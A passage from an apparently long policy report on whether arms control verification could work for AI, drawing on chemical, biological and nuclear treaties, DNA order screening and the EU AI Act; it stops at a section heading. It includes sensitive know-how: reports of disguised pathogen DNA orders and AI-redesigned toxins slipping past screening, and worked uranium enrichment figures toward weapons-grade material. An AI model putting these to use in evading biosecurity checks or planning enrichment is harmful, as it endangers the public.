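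Integration is how widely a technology has spread through the armed forces and the civilian economy. Vaynman and Volpe measure it by the technology's range of uses and its marginal cost (the cost of one more unit), since cheap technologies spread more easily. Nuclear technology is expensive and has few uses, while small drones are cheap and have many.

Low distinguishability increases the amount of inspection an agreement needs, and high integration makes that inspection more dangerous for the state that allows it, because inspectors see more than they came to check. Suppose a treaty banned armed drones and inspectors visited a civilian drone factory. They might learn how many military drones the country could build in a war, which sites to sabotage, and how a company makes its best power systems.

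The table shows what Vaynman and Volpe expect from each combination and how often states reached an agreement in the cases they studied.

| Distinguishability | Integration | Expected result | Cases | Cases with an agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Few obstacles to agreement | 2 | 2 |
| Low | Low | Agreements with intrusive inspections, which states can tolerate | 6 | 3 |
| High | High | Agreements that states monitor from outside or through restricted inspections | 16 | 16 |
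| Low | High | A "dead zone" with almost no workable agreements | 5 | 1 |

In the dead zone, only intrusive access would reveal cheating, but that access would give away too much for states to grant it.

### The evidence from 24 technologies

To test the theory, Vaynman and Volpe listed every technology that modern states have used as a distinct weapon or as a platform for carrying weapons. They checked the list against arms control agreements from 1816 to 2010 and arrived at 24 technologies. They rated distinguishability as high or low, rated military and civilian integration separately, and studied negotiations for signs that detection or disclosure problems had shaped the result. Because five technologies changed category over time, there were 29 cases. They found strong support for the theory in 23 cases, moderate support in one, neutral evidence in five, and contradicting evidence in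 none.

Biological weapons since 1953 are the moderate case. States agreed to ban them without agreeing on how to verify the ban. Early firearms and hypersonic vehicles are neutral because states had other reasons not to limit them. Airships, railcars and torpedoes are neutral because victors imposed the limits on defeated countries.

The lack of contrary cases is weaker evidence for the theory than it seems. Chemical weapons and recent biological weapons are both rated low on distinguishability, low on military integration and high on civilian integration. Yet Vaynman and Volpe place chemical weapons in the category where inspections should work and biological weapons in the dead zone, and each case then fits the theory. If they had put both in the same category, one would have counted against it. They also count motor vehicles as strong support for the dead zone, though their summary of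 results lists no attempt to negotiate limits on them. The clear failures in the dead zone are therefore cyber weapons, drones and space technology.

Technologies that changed category provide better evidence because the same governments negotiated before and after the change. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. American satellites could find Soviet launch sites, but the Soviet Union used the same boosters and facilities for missiles and spacecraft. The Americans asked to inspect both, the Soviets refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s the missiles were in hardened silos, while space rockets were larger and still used open pads. The Americans stopped asking for inspections, and the two sides agreed to limit their missiles.

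In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019), Coe and Vaynman credit the same breakthrough to better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe point instead to a 1971 American intelligence estimate that emphasised differences between the rockets. Both probably helped, so it is hard to say how much distinguishability contributed on its own. In a later book, Vaynman argues that uncertainty from domestic political change, such as a new leader or social unrest, can also make arms control possible.

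### The failed ban on anti-satellite weapons

Space technology moved into the dead zone. In the 1960s satellites had narrow purposes, and American intelligence agencies could generally tell scientific ones from military ones. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit without a system to verify the ban. During the 1970s both superpowers built spacecraft that could manoeuvre and dock with one another, and a craft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. Armed forces meanwhile came to depend on satellites for navigation and targeting, and businesses used them for shipping and surveying.

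The United States and the Soviet Union tried to ban anti-satellite weapons in 1978–79, 1981–82 and 1987–89, and failed each time. In the first round, Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to include the American Space Shuttle in the ban. The Americans said they would not use it as a weapon, but they struggled to find a way for the Soviets to verify this. The Americans also suspected that Soviet satellites could conceal weapons. Inspections might have settled these doubts, but in 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that the information inspections disclosed could "create an unacceptable risk".

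Cold War hostility alone can't explain why the anti-satellite talks failed, because the United States and the Soviet Union signed a missile treaty in June 1979 and another in 1987. The Reagan administration's public objections should be treated with more caution. It was developing its own anti-satellite weapon, and a government that doesn't want a ban has reason to call it unverifiable.

### Transparency against security

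The problem in these talks was an example of what Coe and Vaynman call the transparency–security trade-off. In their mathematical model, one state may arm in secret while another watches it. Let τ be the probability that the watching state detects secret arming in a given period. To deter cheating, τ must be at least some minimum, τ_min, which is higher if the first state could arm quickly or would gain a lot by arming.

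Deterring cheating takes some minimum level of openness, τ_min. If the watching state can reach it with its own spies and satellites, the two states can make a deal without inspections. Otherwise the watched state has to let inspectors in, and they may discover its weaknesses. Above some level of openness, τ_max, the watching state would gain more by using what it has learned to attack or build up its own forces than by keeping the deal. An agreement with inspections is possible only if τ_min ≤ τ_max. For instance, if deterring cheating takes a detection rate of 0.6 but inspections become unsafe above 0.4, no level of inspection will satisfy both states.

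Coe and Vaynman show that if inspections revealed nothing except cheating, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. In the repeated game described earlier, a deal might not be possible when the prize was very large. One difference is that the payoffs in that game were fixed, whereas in Coe and Vaynman's model the watching state can offer concessions in return for compliance.

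The Washington and London naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 did without inspections. They limited the total tonnage of each navy's battleships and aircraft carriers, along with the size and design of smaller warships. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty considered inspections "clearly unnecessary" for counting ships and measuring guns. Spies could miss a small excess in tonnage but not a large one. The treaties held back competition in large warships until the mid-1930s, but rivals' ability to see a violation coming didn't stop Japan from abandoning them then.

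The same powers failed to limit their armies and air forces. A factory that made airliners could soon make bombers, so any limit would have required inspectors. Inspectors had already worked in Germany after the First World War, but Britain refused inspections at home because they would have shown that its stocks of war material were dangerously low, and France might then have doubted Britain's promise to defend it. This history fits the trade-off well, but it is hard to reconcile with Vaynman and Volpe's rating of fixed-wing aircraft as highly distinguishable for the whole period since 1903.

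The trade-off can also make an innocent state look guilty. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, yet it kept obstructing inspections of Saddam Hussein's palaces and security service. Coe and Vaynman attribute this to his fear that the United States would use what inspectors learned to help overthrow him. The Americans took his resistance as evidence that he was hiding weapons.

### Why AI may fall in the dead zone

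Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to fall in the dead zone, and they call the obstacles to controlling AI "insurmountable". Any sign of a system's purpose would probably lie in its code, so inspectors would need access to its inner workings. Because AI is likely to spread through most military and commercial systems, this access could expose weaknesses far beyond the system under inspection.

That is too confident for their evidence. AI isn't in their data set because they excluded enabling technologies, such as electricity, which improve weapons but aren't weapons themselves. They explain that states gain little from mutual restraint on such technologies and so have little reason to seek it. The forecast for AI is therefore based on the theory and a few dead-zone cases.

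Two years later, the same two authors were more hopeful in their chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). They still put AI in the dead zone but proposed that governments deliberately make military AI distinguishable from civilian AI. Leading states and companies would form a cartel whose members put digital watermarks on their military systems, ran them on separate chips or networks, and kept human-readable records of their decisions. Companies would join to win government contracts and avoid being shut out of markets. The chapter acknowledges that the plan would fail if cheating could bring a large or lasting secret advantage.

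Proponents of watermarking military AI systems compare it with putting missiles in silos, which made them easier to tell from space rockets. But governments built silos to protect missiles from attack, and the visible difference was a by-product. A watermark offers an army no such protection. An army that wanted to hide a system would leave the watermark off, and an inspector who found an unmarked system still wouldn't know whether it was civilian. Running military AI on separate networks is a better idea because armies already want such networks for security.

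### Regulating behaviour instead

For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest managing what states do rather than what they possess. Other states would then look for the effects of an action and would not need to inspect the systems behind it. But they could respond only after the damage was done. This may be tolerable for espionage or a brief network failure, but it is a poor safeguard against an attack that a country might not survive.

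*The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*, published by the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, supports both approaches. It predicts that negotiators will limit capabilities that can be monitored and that threaten nuclear deterrents, as well as behaviour that could escalate a crisis.

Enforcing a rule on behaviour still requires identifying who acted. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller argues that no state could bomb American AI facilities anonymously, though one might hack or sabotage them without being identified. Attacks that are easy to hide may do less damage, he adds, so the most destructive ones may be the easiest to attribute. An engineered pathogen could be an exception.

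Some rules also require proof that AI was involved. One example is a rule that a person must approve every target, because a missile strike looks the same from outside whether an officer or software chose the target. The army under suspicion holds the records that would show who or what chose it, so an outsider would need access to those records and perhaps to the software itself. States refuse that kind of access in the dead zone. A ban on attacking nuclear command systems doesn't require such proof, because it applies whether a person or a program carried out the attack. Regulating behaviour therefore avoids the access problem only when the forbidden act is visible and it doesn't matter whether AI was responsible.

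### Large training runs and newer proposals

Large training runs have a physical footprint that most military applications of AI lack, but it reveals a run's approximate size rather than its purpose. A model for writing business software and one for attacking networks could be trained in identical data centres. A rule that forbade only training for military purposes would therefore remain in the dead zone.

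Capping the size of all training runs avoids this difficulty because inspectors don't need to know what a model is for. Coe and Vaynman describe a similar option between the world wars, when the great powers could have banned all mechanised vehicles, including civilian ones, and monitored the ban without inspections. But they would have lost the vehicles' value to their economies. A compute cap would likewise sacrifice benefits to medicine and science.

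The cap would still require some inspection. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that the same cluster of chips may serve researchers, customers, spies and soldiers. An inspector who measured its activity could learn how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power and where the bottlenecks are. In Vaynman and Volpe's terms, very large training runs are fairly distinguishable and highly integrated. States have often limited such technologies, but they relied on outside monitoring or restricted what inspectors could see.

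The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles shows how to restrict inspections without making them useless. The United States at first proposed inspections anywhere, at any time. The Soviets refused, and the Americans eventually realised they couldn't accept such inspections themselves. Coe and Vaynman describe the solution, which included a sensor at a missile factory that could show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of other missiles.

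Daley considers whether AI chips could do something similar. Under the agreement he examines, the United States and China would declare in advance any training run above a set size and allow it to be monitored. This would give each side warning without capping what the other could build. The chips could use cryptography to prove how they had been used without revealing the training method. He wants such systems to have "filterability", meaning they separate proof of compliance from secrets and let the inspected state check what the inspectors collected. Researchers have measured and reduced information leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but nobody has shown that these methods would work across a whole agreement against a hostile state.

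Daley warns that better monitoring could also make agreement harder. AI could infer a laboratory's plans by combining a data centre's compliance records with satellite images and data on hiring and electricity use. The inspected state would then share less, raising doubts that lead the other side to demand more access. This is plausible, but he gives no example of better monitoring preventing an agreement, and satellites and the missile sensor made agreements easier. The danger is greater with AI because states can store the data and analyse it later with more capable systems.

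How much doubt to accept is a political decision. In 1963 seismologists couldn't always tell an underground nuclear test from an earthquake, so verifying a complete test ban would have required inspections. The Soviet Union offered three a year and the United States wanted seven, but neither number came from a technical calculation. The two governments eventually signed a treaty that left out underground tests. An AI agreement would need a similar decision about how large a hidden training run to tolerate, and inspectors would have to detect a violation before the developer finished the model and copied it. Scientists spent two decades developing the monitoring methods for a later test-ban treaty, which Daley considers far too long for AI.

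## What chemical, biological and nuclear rules show

For a century, governments have tried to ban chemical, biological and nuclear weapons without giving up the industries that use the same materials. Their treaties draw the line between permitted and forbidden activity in different places.

| Treaty | What it forbids | What it leaves open | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva Protocol (1925) | Using poison gas or germs in war | Research, manufacture and storage | Nobody |
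| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | Acquiring nuclear weapons, for all but five states | Making reactor fuel | International inspectors |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Making or holding germs and toxins without a peaceful purpose | Medicine, research and defence | Nobody |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | Making, holding or using toxic chemicals except for permitted purposes | Industry, medicine, defence and policing | International inspectors |

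### A ban on use alone

The Geneva Protocol restricts only the use of weapons. Zanders (2025), in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*, recounts that it came out of a conference on the arms trade, where the United States proposed banning exports of war gases. Delegates had no good way to tell a war gas from an industrial chemical. Countries without a chemical industry also objected that an export ban would leave them unable to respond to a neighbour that had one. The Italian delegate argued that banning gas warfare mattered far more than restricting trade, and the conference banned gas warfare instead. Vaynman and Volpe add that other states could observe battlefield use more easily than any other activity.

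The objection to the export ban is that trade controls favour the countries that already make the product. The same objection would apply to AI under Ferguson's plan to reserve the most capable models for two governments.

The French politician René Viviani pointed out the weakness of a use rule in 1920. He told a League of Nations committee that nobody could prevent the use of gas without preventing its manufacture, which would be harder than preventing the manufacture of guns. Earlier that year, the League's military advisers had concluded that limits on peacetime production wouldn't stop armies from using gas in war, and that a ban on laboratory research was out of the question. Koonin argues much the same about AI.

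The Protocol also worked like a contract. Its parties accepted the ban only "as between themselves", so it didn't protect a state that hadn't joined, and it lapsed once an enemy broke it. Many governments stated this in reservations when they ratified. NTI, an American security think tank, concludes that this turned the Protocol into a "no-first-use agreement". Armies could still legally build stocks of gas for retaliation, and they did. When a later treaty made governments declare their stocks, eight countries declared a total of 72,304 tonnes, according to NACWC, India's national authority for chemical weapons.

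The best evidence that the Geneva Protocol worked comes from the Second World War, when Germany, Britain and the United States all had large stocks of gas but did not use it on each other's armies. But each feared retaliation, and many generals disliked a weapon that slowed their own troops, so the Protocol only partly explains why gas was not used.

The Geneva Protocol failed to protect victims who couldn't retaliate with chemical weapons. Italy used mustard gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, although both countries were parties. Japan, which had signed but not ratified, used gas in China. Iraq attacked Iranian troops with mustard gas and nerve agents in the 1980s. In March 1988 it also gassed thousands of Kurds to death at Halabja, inside its own borders, and NTI notes that the Protocol implicitly leaves out internal conflicts.

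Zanders explains that the Protocol still gave the UN a legal basis for examining the attacks in the Iran–Iraq War. Investigators could identify the chemicals from wounds and soil without visiting Iraqi factories, but they arrived after the attacks. BnB Legal's *Geneva Protocol 1925* records that a conference in Paris in January 1989 reaffirmed the Protocol, but the conference imposed no penalty on Iraq.

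A ban on some military use of AI might well follow the same pattern, restraining states that could retaliate in kind but doing little for countries without comparable systems. It would also be easier to break than a ban on gas. An army that has stored gas must still load and fire it, whereas a state that gave up one use of a model would probably keep running the same model for other work. Many uses of AI also leave nothing that an outsider could collect, unlike gas, which leaves residues in soil and blood.

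### The purpose test for chemicals

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, made possession illegal too. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out the inspections. The treaty has 193 parties, according to TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague*. Article II, in the text the OPCW publishes, counts every toxic chemical as a weapon "except where intended for purposes not prohibited" by the treaty, as long as the "types and quantities" fit those purposes. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, research and medicine, protection against chemical weapons, and law enforcement. Armies may also use toxic chemicals for purposes that don't depend on their toxicity, such as rocket fuel.

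This rule is known as the general purpose criterion. Zanders traces it to League of Nations committees that took up a problem left over from 1925, how to tell legitimate uses of a chemical from forbidden ones. Suppose a waterworks needs 50 tonnes of chlorine a year to disinfect drinking water. The same chlorine becomes a weapon when an army puts it in cylinders to drop on a village. Inspectors can't observe intentions, but they can check which chemicals a site holds and in what quantities. If the waterworks buys 5,000 tonnes in a year, it has to explain the excess, and it has no legitimate reason to hold any amount of sarin, a nerve agent.

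Because the test doesn't depend on a list, it also covers poisons that nobody foresaw. In February 2026 five European governments concluded that Alexei Navalny, the Russian opposition leader, had been poisoned with epibatidine, a toxin from a South American frog. Russia denies poisoning him. Chemists have made epibatidine in laboratories since the 1990s to look for new painkillers. It isn't on the treaty's lists, but states didn't have to amend the treaty to cover it. OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) explains that any toxic chemical counts as a weapon if someone uses its toxicity to kill or harm people.

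The lists, called schedules, tell inspectors where to look.

| Category | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Weapons and close ingredients with few other uses; no country may hold more than one tonne in total | Sarin |
| Schedule 2 | Chemicals with modest commercial uses | Thiodiglycol, an ingredient of some inks and of mustard gas |
| Schedule 3 | Chemicals that industry makes in large quantities | Phosgene, which killed soldiers in the First World War and now goes into plastics |
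| Other organic chemicals | Plants that make more than 200 tonnes a year, or 30 tonnes of one chemical with phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | Many ordinary chemical works |

Governments declare the relevant plants every year, and inspectors visit a selection. A visit opens with a briefing by plant staff, which should last no more than three hours under NACWC's guidance. The inspectors then compare the equipment and records with the declaration and may take samples. They can set their instruments to report only chemicals that matter to the treaty, which protects the plant's other secrets. This is an early version of the "filterability" that Daley wants from AI chips. Protecting trade secrets was a condition of having inspections at all, since Vaynman and Volpe find that chemical companies pressed negotiators for it.

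By August 2015, OPCW had completed 3,000 industry inspections. Diplomat Magazine (2015) reports that the four it finished on the day it reached that total found the sites in compliance. Such results are reassuring about declared plants, but a government that wanted to cheat would be unlikely to do so at a plant it had declared. OPCW has typically planned about 241 inspections a year, and governments had declared about 5,400 plants and facilities by 2013, so an average site would be inspected roughly once in 22 years, though inspectors visit riskier sites more often. Any party can also demand a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site in another country, but no government has ever done so.

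### What the chemical inspectors missed

The Convention's largest achievement is the destruction of the stocks that the Geneva Protocol had left in place. Inspectors watched eight countries destroy everything they had declared. A plant in Kentucky destroyed the last item, a rocket filled with sarin, in July 2023.

Syria shows that a government can leave weapons out of its declaration. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, and inspectors verified the destruction of its declared stock by the following year, but President Bashar al-Assad kept using chemical weapons, as Homeland Security Newswire's *Chemical Security Is National Security* recounts. His government had declared 26 sites, but more than 100 others may have been involved, according to the United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria’s Chemical Weapons*. In the spring of 2026, with Assad gone and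 a new government cooperating, inspectors confirmed that he had hidden dozens of chemical munitions from them. Syria began destroying these in August.

Even a cooperative government can lose track of evidence. In January 2026, OPCW inspectors went to a military base near Aleppo to examine 75 undeclared gas cylinders. Syrian officials told them the cylinders had gone to a scrapyard a month earlier.

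Attributing an attack is slow as well. In the same month OPCW published its finding that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped a gas cylinder on Kafr Zeita in October 2016, injuring 35 people. OPCW's staff have a mandate to name those responsible for attacks in Syria, but for any other country the member states must decide case by case.

This limit matters in Ukraine. The Convention lets police use riot control agents such as tear gas but forbids armies to use them as a method of warfare, so for these chemicals it works as a use rule. The OPCW confirmed that samples from the battlefield contained CS, a tear gas, but this doesn't prove which army released it. A Ukrainian national report blames Russia, and the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties* calls that report's conclusions clear. Britain wants the OPCW to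 independently identify those responsible, but member states have not yet given it that task.

A purpose rule for AI could copy the Convention's test of intention. A law might forbid holding any model for the purpose of attacking other people's networks. Such a law would cover models that nobody has built yet, just as the Convention covered epibatidine. Quantity would help much less, because one copy of a model is enough for a permitted or a prohibited purpose, and more copies cost almost nothing. An inspector could measure how much computing power the model uses, but a bank that scans its own software all day might use more than a thief.

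The type of model is a more promising clue to its purpose. A company that had trained a model on thousands of successful break-ins and removed its safeguards would struggle to call it a defensive tool, though a firm that tests other companies' security might have legitimate reasons to do both. Destruction would also be harder to confirm than it was for chemicals, because inspectors can watch a tonne of nerve agent burn but can't show that a government has deleted its last copy of a model.

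### Biology without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention applied a similar test two decades earlier. Its parties may not develop, make or keep germs or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. But the treaty has no inspectors. A party that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. A treaty without inspections was easier to accept because the United States had given up its biological weapons in 1969 and many governments doubted that such weapons were of much military use.

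The Soviet Union was one of the three official custodians of the Biological Weapons Convention. It expanded its weapons programme anyway, through Biopreparat, a new organisation that officially made vaccines and medicines. The programme employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in laboratories that looked civilian. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. The American government was suspicious, but it had no right to inspect the site, and some respected Western scientists found the official story plausible. The truth came out slowly, after a Biopreparat director, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

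Without inspections, other countries couldn't settle their suspicions about the Soviet biological weapons programme for 13 years after the Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak. The lack of inspections didn't cause the programme, though, and a government that worked so hard to hide it might have deceived inspectors too.

Iraq shows that inspections can work in biology when the inspectors have enough access. After its defeat in 1991, Iraq had to admit UN inspectors, who found that it had imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium, the nutrient in which bacteria multiply. Its hospitals could not have used nearly that much, and about 17 tonnes were missing. In 1995 Iraq admitted that it had made anthrax and botulinum toxin for weapons. The quantity test had worked, though on an ingredient rather than the germs themselves. Few states would accept such access without first losing a war. In 2001 the United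 States rejected a plan for inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention, partly because it thought they would expose commercial and defence secrets without catching cheats.

Biology resembles AI more than chemistry does. A tiny sample of bacteria can be grown into enough for a weapon, much as a stolen model can be copied thousands of times, and the equipment that makes vaccines can also make weapons. The Soviet Union's secret breach of the Biological Weapons Convention is therefore a warning about any rule that limits AI by purpose and relies on states to keep their word.

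The comparison is less discouraging about the chance that insiders will reveal secret work. A frontier laboratory, like Biopreparat, needs many skilled employees, and any of them may talk. This is a reason to take the whistleblower protections in California's SB 53 seriously. But Biopreparat operated for 16 years before a defector exposed it, and a model can become dangerous much faster.

### Checking orders for DNA

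A biologist who wants a gene can order it as synthetic DNA from a company. Many suppliers compare each order with the genes of dangerous viruses and toxins. If they find a match, they check who the customer is and why the customer wants it. In this report's terms, this screening is an access rule. It applies at the point of purchase, before anyone has made a pathogen, and it works the same way whether a person or an AI system designed the sequence.

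Most orders match nothing dangerous and go through without delay, so the supplier doesn't need to judge every biology laboratory. The burden falls on the small number of customers whose orders do match something dangerous. A university that studies influenza vaccines, for example, can explain why it needs influenza genes.

But screening is incomplete. The leading companies formed a consortium with common screening standards in 2009, but membership is voluntary and customers can buy from non-members. American rules issued in 2024 would have required federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen, but in May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace them. In a 2023 test, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used simple disguises to order fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, and 36 of 38 suppliers shipped them.

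Koonin warns that AI adds another weakness. In 2025, a team led by Microsoft scientists used AI to redesign toxic proteins so that their genes no longer resembled the originals. Screening software missed many of them. Even after its makers updated it, the software missed about 3% of the designs that seemed most likely to work. That leaves a real gap, but the update also shows that defenders can improve a check quickly when only a few companies operate it.

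For AI in general, the nearest equivalent is a cloud company that checks its large customers and can refuse to run a suspicious job, just as a DNA supplier can refuse an order. The parallel fails once someone has a model on their own computers. Whoever designs a pathogen still has to obtain physical DNA, whereas someone who uses a model to write malicious code already has the finished weapon and can send it anywhere.

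### Nuclear fuel and the bomb

The Non-Proliferation Treaty permits more work that could also lead to a weapon than the chemical and biological rules do. Vaynman and Volpe describe it as narrowly focused on weapons. States without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, but they may still produce fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that can sustain a nuclear explosion, if they let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check what it is for.

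The American government knew this was risky. A 1957 CIA report said that a country with a fairly large civilian nuclear programme would need little further investment to start making weapons. Ten years later a senior official said that spies could often find a nuclear plant but, without inspections, usually couldn't learn what went on inside.

States let inspectors in partly because inspecting nuclear plants reveals little about the rest of a country's military. West German officials worried in 1967 that the Soviet Union would use IAEA inspectors to steal industrial secrets. But they also saw that inspections would let Moscow confirm that West Germany wasn't building a bomb, which would give Moscow less reason to attack.

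A calculation shows how far the permitted work goes. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need 3–5%, and bomb designers prefer about 90%. An enrichment plant separates uranium into a product with more uranium-235 and waste, called tails, with less. Engineers measure the effort in separative work units (SWU). For feed, product and tails weighing F, P and W kilograms, with uranium-235 fractions f, p and w, the work is

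SWU = P·V(p) + W·V(w) − F·V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) ln[x/(1 − x)]

Conservation of mass gives F = P(p − w)/(f − w) and W = F − P, where F, P and W are the masses of feed, product and tails, and f, p and w are their uranium-235 fractions. If the tails contain 0.3% uranium-235, making one kilogram of 90% uranium takes 218 kg of natural uranium and 193 separative work units (SWU). A plant that stops at 4.5%, a typical level for reactor fuel, has done 133 of those 193 SWU, or 69% of the work. The next table extends the calculation to higher levels.

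| Enrichment | Uranium still to process per kg of 90% product | Share of the work done |
|---|---|---|
| 0.711% (natural) | 218 kg | 0% |
| 4.5% (reactor fuel) | 21 kg | 69% |
| 20% | 4.6 kg | 90% |
| 60% | 1.5 kg | 98% |
| 90% (weapons-grade) | 1 kg | 100% |

Much of the work comes early because that is when the plant has to remove most of the unwanted uranium. By the time it has made reactor fuel, it has removed 197 of the 217 kg that will end up as waste.

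The last steps can therefore be quick. A plant that makes 20 tonnes of 4.5% fuel a year, roughly enough for one large reactor, performs about 125,000 SWU annually. A first bomb might take 28 kg of 90% uranium. Making that from reactor fuel requires about 1,660 SWU, or five days of the plant's capacity. Engineers would need extra time to rearrange the centrifuges that do the separating and to turn the product into a weapon.

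### Counting nuclear material

The IAEA defines a "significant quantity" of nuclear material as roughly the amount from which it can't rule out that a state could make a bomb. This is 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (20% or more), or 75 kg of uranium-235 in less enriched uranium. Inspectors aim to detect the loss of one significant quantity within a month for separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and within a year for reactor fuel. These deadlines are based on how long a state would need to turn each material into bomb parts.

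To check a plant, inspectors take its opening stock, add what arrived and subtract what left. They compare the result with what they find on site and call the difference "material unaccounted for". It is rarely zero, because scales are imperfect and material sticks to the inside of pipes.

At a very large plant, these errors can hide the loss of enough plutonium for a bomb. Suppose a plant extracts 8,000 kg of plutonium a year from used fuel, and the standard error of its annual balance is 1%, or 80 kg. For inspectors to have a 95% chance of detecting a loss, with a 5% false alarm rate, the loss has to be about 3.3 times the standard error, or roughly 260 kg (33 significant quantities). Inspectors therefore calculate the balance more than once a year. They also use seals and cameras to check whether anyone has moved material.

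Nuclear material accounting has caught at least one violation. North Korea told the IAEA that it had separated a small amount of plutonium once, but in 1992 inspectors' samples indicated that it had done so several times. Nobody managed to stop North Korea, which later expelled the inspectors, announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

In the 1980s, Iraq avoided the International Atomic Energy Agency's (IAEA) count of nuclear material by secretly building undeclared enrichment equipment, some of it at a site that inspectors regularly visited to check other buildings. Inspectors discovered this after the 1991 Gulf War, and the IAEA then drew up the Additional Protocol, which gives it more information and wider access in countries that accept it.

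Governments also began to restrict the permitted work itself. India, which never joined the treaty, exploded a nuclear device in 1974 using plutonium from a Canadian-supplied reactor that it had promised to use peacefully. In response, the main exporting countries formed a group to control sales of nuclear equipment. In 2015 Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% and to keep only about 200 kg at that level. Enriching that whole stock to 90% would have yielded less than 8 kg, well short of what a bomb needs. The United States left the agreement in 2018. By June 2025 Iran had about 440 kg at 60%, enough for around ten bombs if enriched a little further. Inspectors had been measuring this stock, but they lost access after Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites that month.

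### What carries over to AI

Only the Geneva Protocol regulated use without regulating development, and governments later added a ban on making and holding the weapons. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty initially permitted enrichment, but governments later restricted it in countries they distrusted. Governments never agreed on inspections for biological weapons, though some companies now check purchases of DNA. This history gives little support to the idea that rules on use are enough for the most dangerous technologies.

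These rules give only limited support to a general cap on AI. None of them stopped chemists or biologists from learning more, and most of the controls apply to particular materials, equipment and quantities. Forbidding companies to build a more capable general-purpose model would be closer to forbidding better chemistry. Supporters of a cap can reply that general capability in AI is itself the hazardous material. Uranium enrichment offers some support for this, since making reactor fuel, which is permitted, involves most of the enrichment work needed for a bomb. If adapting a general model for a forbidden task takes 1% of the compute used to train it, the permitted work is about 99% of the total, an even larger share than for reactor fuel.

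Accounting worked for uranium and plutonium because nobody can copy them and a bomb needs a minimum amount. Chips share the first property, and they are easier to count than plutonium dissolved in acid because each can carry a serial number. A chip register could therefore leave less material unaccounted for than a nuclear plant's records do.

The IAEA has used the same threshold of 8 kg of plutonium for decades, but the number of chips needed for a given capability falls as training methods improve. Inspectors would therefore have to search for ever smaller diversions from a growing world stock of chips. Once a developer had finished training a model, inspectors could not tell by counting chips where copies of it had gone.

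The nuclear treaty is also a poor precedent for an agreement between the United States and China. Both are among the five states it allows to keep nuclear weapons, and it doesn't require either to open its military programme to the IAEA. Other countries accepted inspections partly in exchange for help with peaceful nuclear power, and a similar offer of access to advanced models might persuade some governments to give up building their own. That would help with the part of Ferguson's plan that keeps the strongest models from other countries. Missile treaties between superpowers are a closer precedent for the part in which the United States and China limit each other.

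## Commercial uses: hiring, credit, medicine and consumer services

Rules on permitted uses of AI should have their best chance of working in commerce. Thousands of ordinary businesses use AI to choose employees, lend money and treat patients, and most of the harm falls on one person at a time. Regulators can find and fine the employer or bank responsible, whereas weapons inspectors have to look for a small number of governments or groups that want to hide what they are doing.

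The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is the most ambitious attempt to regulate AI by use. It excludes military systems and classifies most other AI by its intended use.

### The tiers of the EU AI Act

AGORA's *EU AI Act* (2024), a copy of the law in a public database, lists the banned practices that make up the top tier. For example, a company may not use AI to infer its employees' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. The police may not use AI to predict that someone will commit a crime solely from a profile of that person.

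The next tier, high-risk AI, is legal if it meets certain conditions. It covers a list of sensitive uses, including hiring and credit, and AI that forms part of a regulated product such as a medical device. A lower tier requires only transparency. Providers must make clear to users that a chatbot is a machine, and must mark the output of image generators as artificial. The Act imposes almost no duties for most other software, such as spam filters.

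The table gives the dates as amended in July 2026 and the maximum fines for large companies, which are the higher of the two figures.

| Category | Example | Applies from | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | Inferring employees' emotions | February 2025 | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |
| High-risk: listed uses | Ranking job applicants | 2 December 2027 | €15 million or 3% |
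| High-risk: regulated products | Diagnostic software | 2 August 2028 | €15 million or 3% |
| Transparency | Chatbots | August 2026; December 2026 for marking by older generators | €15 million or 3% |
| General-purpose models | The model behind a chatbot | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | €15 million or 3% |

Most of the bans cover selling a system as well as using it. The newest ones, in force since 2 December 2026, concern AI that makes sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. Under the amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), a user breaks the ban only by using a system to make such material. A supplier breaks it by selling a system that is intended to make such material, or one that foreseeably produces it and lacks reasonable safeguards. Companies may still develop the technical ability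 to generate images.

This division of labour is sensible because the police can find the companies that offer these services, but not every teenager who uses one to make a fake nude of a classmate. It also means that the EU's clearest ban on a use relies on suppliers to prevent that use.

### A tool that ranks job applicants

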